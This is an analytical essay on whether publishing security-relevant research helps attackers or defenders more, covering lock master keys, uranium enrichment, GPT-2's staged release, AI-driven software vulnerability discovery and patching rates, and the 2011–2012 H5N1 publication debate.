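Defenders may also already have the knowledge, or be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a publication can give defenders an idea for a defense or a warning. A warning is valuable when there are many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about this one. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, people are probably already worried about it, so a warning adds little.

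A warning helps defenders only if somebody acts on it, so Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people would work on a solution because of the publication, and whether a solution exists. A superficial change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be hard to remove because it is part of what makes the system useful. Detecting an attack helps only if it lets defenders stop or deter it. Some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any defense.

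Once a fix exists, it has to reach everyone at risk. A website's owner can protect all its visitors by changing the code in one place. Other fixes depend on millions of people each doing something, and people are more likely to click "update" than to buy a new front door.

These last factors explain why publishing a software flaw often favors defense, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a fix. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and vendors can distribute it over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with research on making viruses, where publication would protect people mainly through a vaccine, and there may not be one.

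The greater the possible harm, the more publication matters, whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Publishing a flaw in Facebook, for example, has a larger effect than publishing the same flaw in a small website. Shevlane and Dafoe also want authors to compare several ways of publishing, since preparing defensive tools first or sharing some details only with other scientists may improve the balance.

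### The master-key flaw

In January 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, publicized a weakness in the locks of offices, apartment buildings and colleges, many of which have a master key that opens every door. He warned in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) that anybody with access to one lock and its ordinary key could make the master key. Doing so took little skill, a metal file and a few blank keys, and it left no evidence.

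Many potential attackers already knew how to copy master keys. Blaze said in *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003) that students and burglars had repeatedly rediscovered the method and passed it on as folklore, and he pointed to internet postings up to 15 years old. Darlington, a former locksmith, wrote in *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed* (2003) that the techniques were over a hundred years old and that every locksmith who had taken the trade association's course on master keys knew them. Most of the locksmiths' customers did not know them.

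For a few days, locksmiths sent Blaze many angry letters. Most complained both that everybody already knew what he had written and that it was much too dangerous to publish. He thought the two complaints canceled each other out.

The complaints are compatible if "everybody" means trained locksmiths and the danger comes from everyone else. In the framework's terms, attackers who had never heard of the method were a script kiddie case, because anyone who had held a key to the building could use the method. The customers were defenders who had no warning. The underlying question was which of these groups would change its behavior more.

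Shevlane and Dafoe stress how hard it was for customers to respond. Blaze admitted that the weakness in master-keyed locks could be completely removed only by giving up master keys, and someone would have to change the locks by hand in each building. Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed*, reported that the prevailing view in the physical security trade was that users aren't the best judges of the threats they face. If that is right, some customers would have ignored the warning and others would have paid for locks they didn't need.

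Blaze stressed the harm that silence had already done. He had heard that the industry had known about the method for over half a century without warning its customers, although resistant designs existed. Customers who didn't know about the risk had no reason to buy those designs, so the designs disappeared from the market. He also suggested cheaper partial measures, such as giving each department its own master system. Before publishing, he spent months quietly telling locksmiths, the police and security specialists. He went public when he saw signs that the details were circulating in the underground.

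His case for publishing is strongest for building owners who had not yet bought locks, and weakest for those who couldn't afford to replace theirs. Settling the question would require knowing how many burglars learned the method from him and how many owners changed their locks.

### Uranium enrichment

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether anyone should have published engineering research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, is one route to a bomb. Publication would have helped countries such as India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities, and neither could have built an adequate defense.

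This case strongly favors offense because knowledge of how to build the weapon transfers poorly to defense. The blueprint of a centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, doesn't help anyone design a better bunker. Knowing the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout does help, and a government can publish that information without explaining how to make the bomb. Giving both rivals the blueprint still favors offense, because each can do more with it as an attacker than as a defender.

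This seems to contradict Van Evera, who counts nuclear weapons as an enormous advantage for defenders. But he asks whether one state can conquer another, while Shevlane and Dafoe ask how much harm people will do on purpose. They acknowledge in a note that the spread of nuclear weapons can deter attacks, because an attacker becomes vulnerable to retaliation. If both countries had arsenals that could survive a first strike, invasion would become less likely, but any war would be far worse. A centrifuge blueprint helps a country make bomb material but doesn't give it a protected arsenal, so invasion might not become less likely.

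### GPT-2 and the borrowed analogy

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that produced plausible prose, but held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a software vendor about a flaw before telling the public.

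Critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 took their arguments from the same field. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and published the code. They argued that malicious actors would easily build their own, that studying the attack would help people prepare, and that obscurity doesn't work. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. Later he published a language model of his own, accepted that such models were dangerous, and said the danger was a reason for openness. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them thought OpenAI's delay of several months was too long because software researchers often wait only about a month.

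Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both camps had borrowed conclusions without checking that the conditions behind them held. People usually lose nothing they value when a software flaw is fixed, but AI that imitates people exploits habits that society relies on. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to fake the voice of a company's chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software patch can fix. Some researchers proposed warning the public about fake text, but constant suspicion is tiring and may also make people doubt what is true.

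The team behind Grover, a model that generates fake news, argued that a model good at generating fake news was also good at spotting it. But when they used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector can do the same filtering, so Shevlane and Dafoe advise against making it freely available. Detecting fake voices might also require someone to monitor phone calls, and the detector would sometimes flag genuine ones.

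On counterfactual possession (whether attackers or defenders would have gained the knowledge without publication), Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some governments could have built such models alone. But they argue for considering all likely wrongdoers, not just the most capable, and most have far less talent and computing power. Many defenders would be companies like Facebook, which employ plenty of AI researchers and would probably have discovered the relevant ideas themselves, so publication helps defenders less.

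"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The argument rests on how attacks and defenses would work, not on counts of misuse, so it supports the comparison between fields better than it supports a verdict on GPT-2. The paper's warning against judging a model by its current limits was sound. Some people had dismissed the risk because GPT-2's text was hard to direct toward a chosen message, but within months other teams had built models that writers could steer with details such as an article's title.

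### "Someone else will publish it"

The Brown students acted on the argument that publishing does no extra harm if another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore this argument. In judging the harm of publishing, they consider what attackers would discover on their own but not what other researchers would publish. They tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

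Suppose ten laboratories can each make a dangerous discovery, and each expects one of the others to publish within a month. Each can correctly say that its own paper makes almost no difference. All ten publish, and attackers get a method they would never have had if all ten had kept quiet. Predicting a discovery's release can also help bring it about. The students who copied GPT-2, for example, had themselves said that somebody would replicate the model.

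Shapiro and Siegel's model supports the opposite conclusion. It depends heavily on whether terrorists already know about a weakness, and a terrorist who read about the weakness in a journal knows it as well as one who discovered it. Comparing publication with withholding also requires considering what other people will do. If a rival paper is certain to appear tomorrow, withholding this one protects the public for only a day. If this paper includes a fix, withholding it could also deprive defenders of their head start.

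Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the related claim that a paper adds little to what is already in print. This exclusion is a good safeguard against a series of small steps that are each harmless compared with the last but together make up a complete method. It makes less sense for information that is already in every library, because researchers cannot withdraw it by agreement.

The rule works best when the other publishers are colleagues who might follow it too. *Protecting Sensitive Information* argues that researchers can show more restraint with information useful to terrorists without formal limits on speech. But voluntary restraint can fail if a single person breaks it, as two students did in 2019. A researcher who knows that others won't cooperate has to choose between following a rule that would be good if everyone followed it and doing the most good given what others will do. Blaze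 largely avoided this dilemma because the people already spreading the master-key method included potential burglars, whose knowledge Shevlane and Dafoe do count.

A company that runs a question-answering model gives the same kind of answer to everyone who asks, so it is choosing a policy. It can still make the excuse that a competitor's model would have answered.

### No weights, numbers or time frame

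Shevlane and Dafoe say that much more work is needed on measuring their factors and weighing them against each other. The lack of a way to weigh them matters little in the enrichment case, where almost every factor favors offense. In the lock case, burglars' prior knowledge and customers' ignorance are reasons to publish, while the ease of the method and the cost of new locks are reasons not to. Two people could agree on all four facts but weigh them differently, and so disagree about whether to publish.

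One factor is whether an effective solution is available. To judge this, Shevlane and Dafoe ask how far the technology itself favors offense, which scholars of war had already failed to agree on how to measure.

Swire's model has the same limitation. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) praised a draft of it but called it only semi-mathematical, because it ranked effects as high or low without attaching numbers. Shapiro and Siegel's model does have thresholds, but using them requires guessing the probabilities, and small changes in the guesses can reverse the answer. They concede that some quantities are unknowable, such as the future value of a scientific finding.

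The people guessing whether knowledge helps attackers or defenders more may also have reasons to prefer secrecy. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 97% said resources for protecting against terrorism had grown since 2000, while 79% said terrorists knew more about potential targets. In the model, both changes favor openness, yet 67% reported that secrecy had increased. One possible reason is fear of blame, since 53% thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness that terrorists then attacked. The respondents were all alumni of one training program, and only 38% of those invited replied, so the percentages may not hold for officials in general.

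The framework also doesn't specify a time period. Publishing the master-key method helped burglars immediately but helped owners only as they replaced their locks. Two people who agree on the facts could therefore reach opposite verdicts if one counts the first year and the other counts the next thirty. Schneier on Security also distinguishes the short term from the long term in its forecast about Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing. It predicts a more dangerous short term, because finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, and a long term in which defenders with AI have the advantage over attackers with AI.

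## Software flaws: how the balance shifts as both sides find more

Software is the standard example of a field where publishing a weakness favors defense. This may not hold for much longer, because AI models now find flaws much faster than people did, and both attackers and defenders can use them. A simple model of the search for flaws suggests that the balance depends on how much of the software both sides have already searched and whether defenders repair what they find.

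### Coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw in a program and wants it fixed usually follows a convention called coordinated disclosure. She reports the flaw privately to the program's maintainers, who confirm it and release an update, or patch, that repairs it. She publishes the details only later. Anthropic describes the industry's usual timetable as publication 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

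The convention favors defenders because maintainers learn about the flaw before the public does. Most attackers don't know where the flaw is while maintainers work on a fix, and by the time attackers can read about it, careful users have already installed the fix. The deadline also gives maintainers a reason to hurry, which they might not have if the finder promised to stay quiet forever. Once the details are public, users know that the update matters and other programmers can check their own code for the same mistake.

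This assumes that maintainers can write a patch within about three months, that users install it, and that no attacker finds the flaw in the meantime. These assumptions were reasonable for well-run software when skilled people found flaws a few at a time.

### A model of the search

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. They measure an attacker's success by the number of zero-days it acquires, meaning flaws it has found and the defender hasn't. They treat everyone with an interest in patching the software as a single defender.

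Suppose the software has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. If the attacker spends A units and the defender spends D, the expected number of zero-days is

$$E[S] = \min(N,A) \times \frac{N - \min(N,D)}{N}$$

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any given one. The formula uses minimums because nobody can find more flaws than exist.

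Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides put equal effort into finding them. If each side finds two, the defender has missed eight of the ten, so the attacker can expect 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 zero-days. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If each finds eight, the figure falls back to 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has no zero-days.

In this example, both sides search more, but neither gains skill or resources relative to the other. When hardly anyone has searched a program, two searchers are unlikely to find the same flaw, so extra effort mostly gives the attacker flaws that the defender hasn't found. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few remain for the attacker to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

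This makes it hard to express the balance as one ratio of costs, as Lynn-Jones did. His definition implies that if $3 million of offense just offsets $1 million of defense, then $6 million just offsets $2 million. In the ten-flaw program, the ratio changes with the defender's effort. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs 1.25 units of effort if the defender has spent 2, 2 units if the defender has spent 5, and 5 units if the defender has spent 8. The defender has spent 1.6, 2.5 and 1.6 times as much as the attacker in these cases, and can still expect one zero-day in each. If the defender has spent 9 units, the attacker needs 10, which is more than the defender has spent.

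In the model, privately reporting one flaw to the maintainers raises D and leaves A unchanged, so it can only help the defender. Releasing a new method of finding flaws, or an AI model that anybody can ask to look for them, raises both. If the release takes each side from finding two flaws to finding five, the attacker gains 0.9 of a zero-day, but if it takes each side from five to eight, the attacker loses 0.9. The same tool can therefore favor offense or defense, and a developer could not tell which from the tool alone. Letting defenders use it first, as Anthropic has tried to do with Mythos Preview, avoids the problem for as long as attackers have nothing similar.

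### When the pattern should appear

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce offensive-then-defensive scaling, although it could also arise without them.

- **Local defense superiority.** Where the defender has fully covered a point, an attack there achieves almost nothing. In the software model, a flaw that both sides have found is useless to the attacker.
- **Defensive saturation.** With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
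- **Gap exploitation.** At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to be well ahead of the defender at one point or more.
- **Aggregative success.** An attack that succeeds at any point achieves something overall, and an attack that fails everywhere achieves nothing.

The same pattern appears in a model of a ground invasion. A defender guards ten points on a border without knowing where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops at a few points, and only those in excess of twice the defender's strength at a point get through. A unit is the largest force that can usefully fit at one point. With one unit on each side, 0.8 units get through, and with two units each, 1.2 do. With four each, the figure falls back to 0.8. With five each, the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't fit more than one unit anywhere,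 so nobody gets through. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued similarly in 1960 that an army needs a certain number of troops for each stretch of front before it can hold the line.

In missile defense, the defender probably can't saturate the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Suppose a warship instead fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get past, so one gets through if the enemy fires 4, and ten get through if it fires 40 and the ship answers with 80 interceptors. Without saturation, the attacker keeps gaining as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe tentatively suggest that swarms of defensive drones might achieve saturation, because drones can hover and coordinate.

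For software, saturation requires defenders to find flaws faster than programmers add them. The model assumes that nobody adds any during the period, but real programs change constantly, and even a repair can introduce a new flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore say the long-run picture would "decisively favor defense" if tools became good enough to find large majorities of the flaws and outpace the arrival of new ones. They call the short-run effect of automated discovery ambiguous.

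*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) argues that changes in quantity are easier to forecast than new kinds of weapon. New weapons call for new tactics, which both sides work out by trial and error, as the armies of 1914 did. Searching more code with better tools is mostly a change in quantity, so its effect on the balance should be relatively easy to forecast. Even so, a forecast needs an estimate of how far along the two sides are in finding a program's flaws, and nobody knows how many flaws a real program has.

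### How often two people find the same flaw

One clue is how often two people independently find the same flaw. If defenders have found only a small share of the flaws, they will rarely have found the ones an attacker knows about.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, thought that finding and patching flaws barely shrinks the supply. People justify this work by saying that each flaw they remove is one fewer for criminals to discover. If so, software should get noticeably better as the work goes on. Rescorla looked for this improvement and found little. His data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for years, as they would if the supply were barely shrinking.

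In a mailing-list exchange in June 2004, Rescorla argued that if a well-meaning researcher finds a bug and tells nobody, there is no reason to believe the bug will lead to a break-in. Thor Lancelot Simon objected that this would be true only if the bugs one person found were uncorrelated with those other people were likely to find, and a lot of experience had taught him the opposite. Rescorla conceded that how often people independently find the same bug was an open question that hadn't been studied enough.

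Two 2017 studies estimated how often different people find the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined a private collection of zero-day flaws and the tools for exploiting them. It estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 6% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined records of flaws in browsers and other widely used software, and estimated that two or more people independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

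The estimates differ partly because they come from different kinds of data. People who sell or stockpile flaws have a reason to pick obscure ones, while bug reports for a popular browser come from many people looking in the same places. Garfinkel and Dafoe say Ablon and Bogart's analysis supports Rescorla, though not conclusively.

Both figures are far below one half, the overlap at which the attacker's advantage peaks in the model. Based on the 2017 evidence, a tool that helped everyone search harder would probably have favored offense at first. But the figures are yearly rates, so the overlap grows if attackers hold on to flaws for a long time. It would reach one half after about eleven years at 6% a year, or about three years at 20%.

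The rates also affect whether to publish a single flaw. By Shapiro and Siegel's threshold, if there is a 6% chance that attackers already know about the flaw, publishing it does more good than harm only if repairs stop more than 94% of the attacks that would have worked. If the chance is 20%, the threshold falls to 80%. Coordinated disclosure makes either threshold easier to reach because the patch comes out before the details, but 94% would still be hard for users to reach.

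### Rediscovery since AI tools arrived

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimized tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than people who each work in their own way. That seems to have happened with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs much of the internet.

In March 2026, Willy Tarreau wrote in *Significant raise of reports* that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the past year that had risen to perhaps ten a week, entirely because of worthless AI-written reports. Since the beginning of 2026 the list had received five to ten a day, and most were correct. Every day, the maintainers were also seeing two people report the same bug using the same or slightly different tools, "something that never happened before."

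According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), Torvalds, who created Linux, was complaining by May that "enormous duplication" had made the list almost unmanageable. The kernel's documentation now includes a note that several researchers often find the same bug on the same day when using AI.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender benefits when both sides use similar tools. If the attacker finds exactly the flaws that the defender finds, and the defender patches them all, the attacker has no zero-days at any level of effort.

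Overlap between finders is less helpful for coordinated disclosure, which relies on the flaw staying secret while the maintainers work. Duplicate reports come from people who report flaws, so they don't directly show what criminals have found. But criminals can use many of the same tools, and if two people independently report a flaw on the same day, a third who won't report it has quite possibly found it too. Linus Torvalds concluded that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*). The Linux kernel project now tells people to treat these bugs as public and send them straight to the relevant maintainers.

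If he is right, waiting 90 days to disclose such a flaw protects users from fewer attackers than it used to and still delays the warning to everyone. The argument is weaker for flaws that only a restricted model can find, since fewer people can repeat the search.

### When defenders find flaws but don't fix them

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone has to write a patch and users have to install it before an attacker exploits the flaw. The following extension, which is not in their paper, allows for flaws that are found but not patched in time.

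Suppose that defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find in time. The chance that a flaw in the attacker's hands is still open is then 1 − fD/N. With equal effort on both sides, and effort no greater than N, the expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is

$$A\left(1 - \frac{fA}{N}\right)$$

These are not all zero-days any more, because the defender may know about a flaw and have failed to close it. For the program with ten flaws:

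| Flaws each side finds | f = 1 | f = 0.8 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 4.65 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 2.88 | 4.80 | 7.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 8.60 |

The attacker's total peaks when A = N/(2f). If defenders fix everything they find, the peak comes when half the flaws have been found. If they fix 80%, it comes at a little over 60%, and if they fix half, it comes only when both sides have found every flaw. If they fix less than half, more searching helps the attacker until no flaws are left to find. After that, only fixing more helps the defender.

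The eventual shift toward defense therefore depends on defenders fixing flaws as well as finding them. The fraction they fix, f, hardly matters at low levels of searching but matters a great deal once the tools are good. With two finds each, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws if defenders fix everything and 1.94 if they fix 14%. Someone who expects AI to favor defense eventually because it will find nearly every flaw is assuming a high f, often without saying so.

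It may also be wrong to treat f as constant. If maintainers have time to fix only three flaws in the period, however many they learn about, the attacker has 2.1 usable flaws when each side finds three, and 5.6 when each side finds eight. As discovery improves, f falls because maintainers learn about more flaws but can't fix more of them.

The problem remains when the two sides tend to find the same flaws. Even if they find exactly the same ones, the attacker can use A(1 − f) of them, which is fewer than in the table but increases linearly with the amount of searching.

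### How many flaws maintainers have patched

The best public numbers on how many flaws get fixed come from Anthropic's search of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. As of May 22, 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, so many patches might still be on the way. Anthropic had probably missed some patches that maintainers released without an announcement. Maintainers were also overloaded. Several told the company that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody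 has patched yet.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) questions these figures. It calls the small number of flaws that maintainers had patched "fishy" and describes Anthropic's refusal to release details as a big problem. Anthropic has since published a coded fingerprint of each finding, so that people can check whether the details it releases later match. This makes it hard to alter a finding after the fact, but it doesn't help outsiders judge the flaws that are still secret.

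Later figures allow a rough check of the first reason, that it was too early to tell. They cover flaws of every severity, so they aren't comparable with the 75 out of 530. On May 22, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported across 281 projects and 97 patched, or 6%, according to a copy Coopersmith (2026) made at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November 2, it showed 5,087 reported across 680 projects and 629 patched, or 12%.

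The share of reported flaws that have been patched has doubled but is still small, and many of the 5,087 reports are recent. A fairer test counts only the 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers by May 22, since by November they had had more than five months to deal with them. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, the share would be only 39%.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company found that many reported findings duplicated others and stopped counting them, so the early total may be too high. Raising the generous figure to one half would require removing more than a fifth of those 1,596 reports. In addition, 3,225 of the November reports went out without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers may also have good reason to leave minor flaws alone, so f could be higher for serious flaws than the total suggests.

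However, "patched" here means only that the maintainers have released a fix. Anthropic notes that the fix may not be widely installed.

Defenders do much better where a company fixes its own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product for businesses patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster mainly because they didn't have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

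The gap can also close under contest conditions. The October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organizers planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. If both percentages are shares of all the planted flaws, the system patched about four in five of those it found, which roughly matches the f = 0.8 column of the table.

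The same tool for finding flaws may favor defense when Mozilla uses it on Firefox and offense when a stranger uses it on a small library with one overworked maintainer. Knowing how well the tool finds flaws is not enough to judge which side it favors.

### Organizations that don't install patches

A patch protects only the people who install it, so f is the share of flaws that maintainers fix in time multiplied by the share of users who install the fixes in time. If maintainers fix 80% of flaws in time and 60% of users install the fixes in time, a typical user is protected against only 48% of the flaws that defenders have found, just under the one-half threshold.

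Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many organizations are in a worse position than this. These "trailing-edge organizations" have old software, few security staff and a habit of postponing updates. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. A business without such a policy may still patch quickly, but other surveys they cite also suggest that many companies don't prioritize patching.

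Their two main cases are from 2017. The WannaCry attack encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused over $4 billion in losses. It succeeded against people who hadn't installed a patch that Microsoft had released about two months earlier. Equifax, the American credit-reporting agency, was warned about a flaw in March and thought it had patched its systems within days, but it had missed one old web application. Intruders started exploiting the flaw in May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and took records on about 148 million Americans.

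Murphy and Stone direct this criticism partly at Garfinkel and Dafoe, whose scaling argument depends on defenders seeing the risk and investing in response. If an attacker invests more and the defender doesn't respond, the attacker gains at every level of investment, regardless of how the balance would shift if both invested equally. Big technology companies roughly fit this assumption, but most other companies don't.

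Companies that are slow to update their software have often escaped attack because there were more vulnerable targets than skilled people to attack them, and a small firm with little worth stealing wasn't worth an attacker's time. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this by making each attack cheaper, letting less skilled people launch attacks, and making it harder for police to identify the attackers. They also expect attackers to turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack much sooner, which would leave users less time to update.

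The most attractive feature of coordinated disclosure is the 45 days or so that users have to install a patch before the flaw's details become public. But the patch itself shows a capable reader roughly what was wrong. If such readers become common, attacks could begin soon after the patch appears, and users who wait for the details before installing it will be exposed.

Murphy and Stone's paper is a forecast, and most of its evidence predates capable AI attackers. Murphy and Stone may also underestimate how much security slow companies get without any effort, for instance by renting services from Google, whose engineers patch the infrastructure for everyone. They accept that some of this protection reaches these companies, but note that such customers usually also run their own software.

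### AI agents attacking and defending the same machine

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested attack and defense directly in 23 matches of 15 minutes each on a commercial training platform. In each match, two teams received identical flawed computers. Each team had one AI agent trying to break into the other team's machine and another trying to repair its own. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, so that neither role had a better one.

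Of the 46 team performances, 13 (28.3%) included a successful break-in and 25 (54.3%) included a patch for at least one flaw, so defenders did better by this measure. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019), meaning that a gap this large would turn up only about 2% of the time if the two rates were really equal.

A website owner gains little by fixing a flaw in a way that takes down the site, however. The platform checked throughout whether each machine's services still worked. Only 11 performances (23.9%) included a patch and kept everything running, and only 7 (15.2%) also kept the other team out. Neither rate differed significantly from the 28.3% for break-ins. The defending agents often lost points by changing settings unrelated to the flaw.

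Balassone and colleagues present the study as the first controlled evidence against claims that AI favors attackers, but the evidence is fairly weak. With 46 performances, the true gap between break-ins and working patches could be anywhere from 14 points in the defenders' favor to 22 points in the attackers', so the result is consistent with parity or a large advantage for either side. On the strictest measure, the raw figures lean toward attackers. The 15-minute limit probably hurt attackers more, since a full break-in takes several steps. Defenders also started with full control of their machines, while attackers had only a network address. Humans sometimes had to redirect the agents, which ran on a model from May 2025. The lead authors work for the company that makes the software running the agents.

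The study does show clearly that the verdict depends heavily on the definition of a successful defense. Across the same 23 matches, the defense success rate was 54% when success meant that the defender patched something, 24% when the service also had to survive, and 15% when it meant that nobody got in. People who disagree about whether AI favors attackers may agree about what happened but define a successful defense differently.

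The difficulty of fixing software without breaking it also helps explain why companies delay updates. A hospital that installs a patch overnight and finds its records system down in the morning has harmed its patients without any attack. An attacker, by contrast, can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten and try again.

### Where expert assessments stand

The 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report gives the standard argument on each side. An attacker needs only one critical flaw, while a defender has to find and patch them all. But an attacker usually has to carry out several actions in a row, and each one gives the defender a chance to notice. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model captures only the first argument because it counts flaws, not completed attacks. A company that monitors its network well can survive a fairly low f.

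*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected arguments of this type and considered how AI might strengthen or weaken each. It did not try to settle whether the result would favor offense or defense.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, was also undecided. It found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations, but couldn't tell whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. An apparent rise might come from better detection. The report concluded that the balance depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards for deployment. For example, it noted that defenders in critical industries can't easily adopt AI tools without an accepted way to check their quality, which attackers don't need.

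Some of these choices would change f more than they change the amount of searching. Anthropic has started working with the Open Source Security Foundation's Alpha-Omega project to help volunteer maintainers sort and process bug reports. If repair is the limit, a dollar spent on this help may do more for defense than one spent finding the next thousand flaws.

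## Pathogen research: expert judgments that changed

Unlike most software flaws, a new virus may have no quick remedy, so a paper that helps someone make one can circulate for years before defenders have a way to counter the virus. Governments and journals have therefore sometimes asked expert committees to judge such papers before publication. In the best-documented case, an American board reversed its advice on two papers in just over three months.

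### The bird-flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that circulates in birds. It rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them, but about 60% of those known to have caught it have died. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, sent his to *Nature*.

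The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee, whether the journals should publish. On December 20, 2011, NIH announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusion, that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. Board members explained their unanimous recommendation the next month in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and judged that the harm from full publication exceeded the benefits.

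The advice was based on the assumption that flu researchers and health officials could still get the details. The government said it was working on a secure way to share them with people who had a legitimate need. In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They concluded that publishing redacted versions of these papers was not viable. Nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the details, delivering them to laboratories around the world and keeping them confidential. Both teams had also used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

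The board met again on March 29 and 30. It now had revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the virus in the field, and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides of that vote.

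| | Whole board, December 2011 | Majority of 12, March 2012 | Minority of 6, March 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the details help somebody cause harm? | Yes, by helping them develop similar viruses | Not in the near term, because no virus described seemed both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, immediately, in Fouchier's paper, but less so in Kawaoka's |
| Would the details help defenders? | Yes, but the general conclusion was enough to alert the public | Yes, in watching for dangerous strains and choosing vaccines to stockpile | Not soon, and they might distract from more important natural mutations |
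| Could officials share the details selectively? | The government was working on a way | Not yet, though they urgently needed to | Not yet, though they urgently needed to |

### Which reasons changed

Some of the change came from the papers. In January, board members wrote that one team's virus stayed highly lethal after it gained the ability to spread between mammals. By March, the researchers had revised their papers and answered questions, and the majority no longer believed this. The minority read the same revised paper and thought Fouchier's viruses still appeared to be as dangerous as the strain he had started with. The experiments couldn't settle the disagreement because, as the WHO meeting had noted, neither study was designed to measure how lethal the modified viruses were.

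The majority also cited new information about how the virus was evolving in nature, which made the details look more useful for spotting dangerous strains. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that the board did not elaborate, so outsiders couldn't check whether this evidence justified the change.

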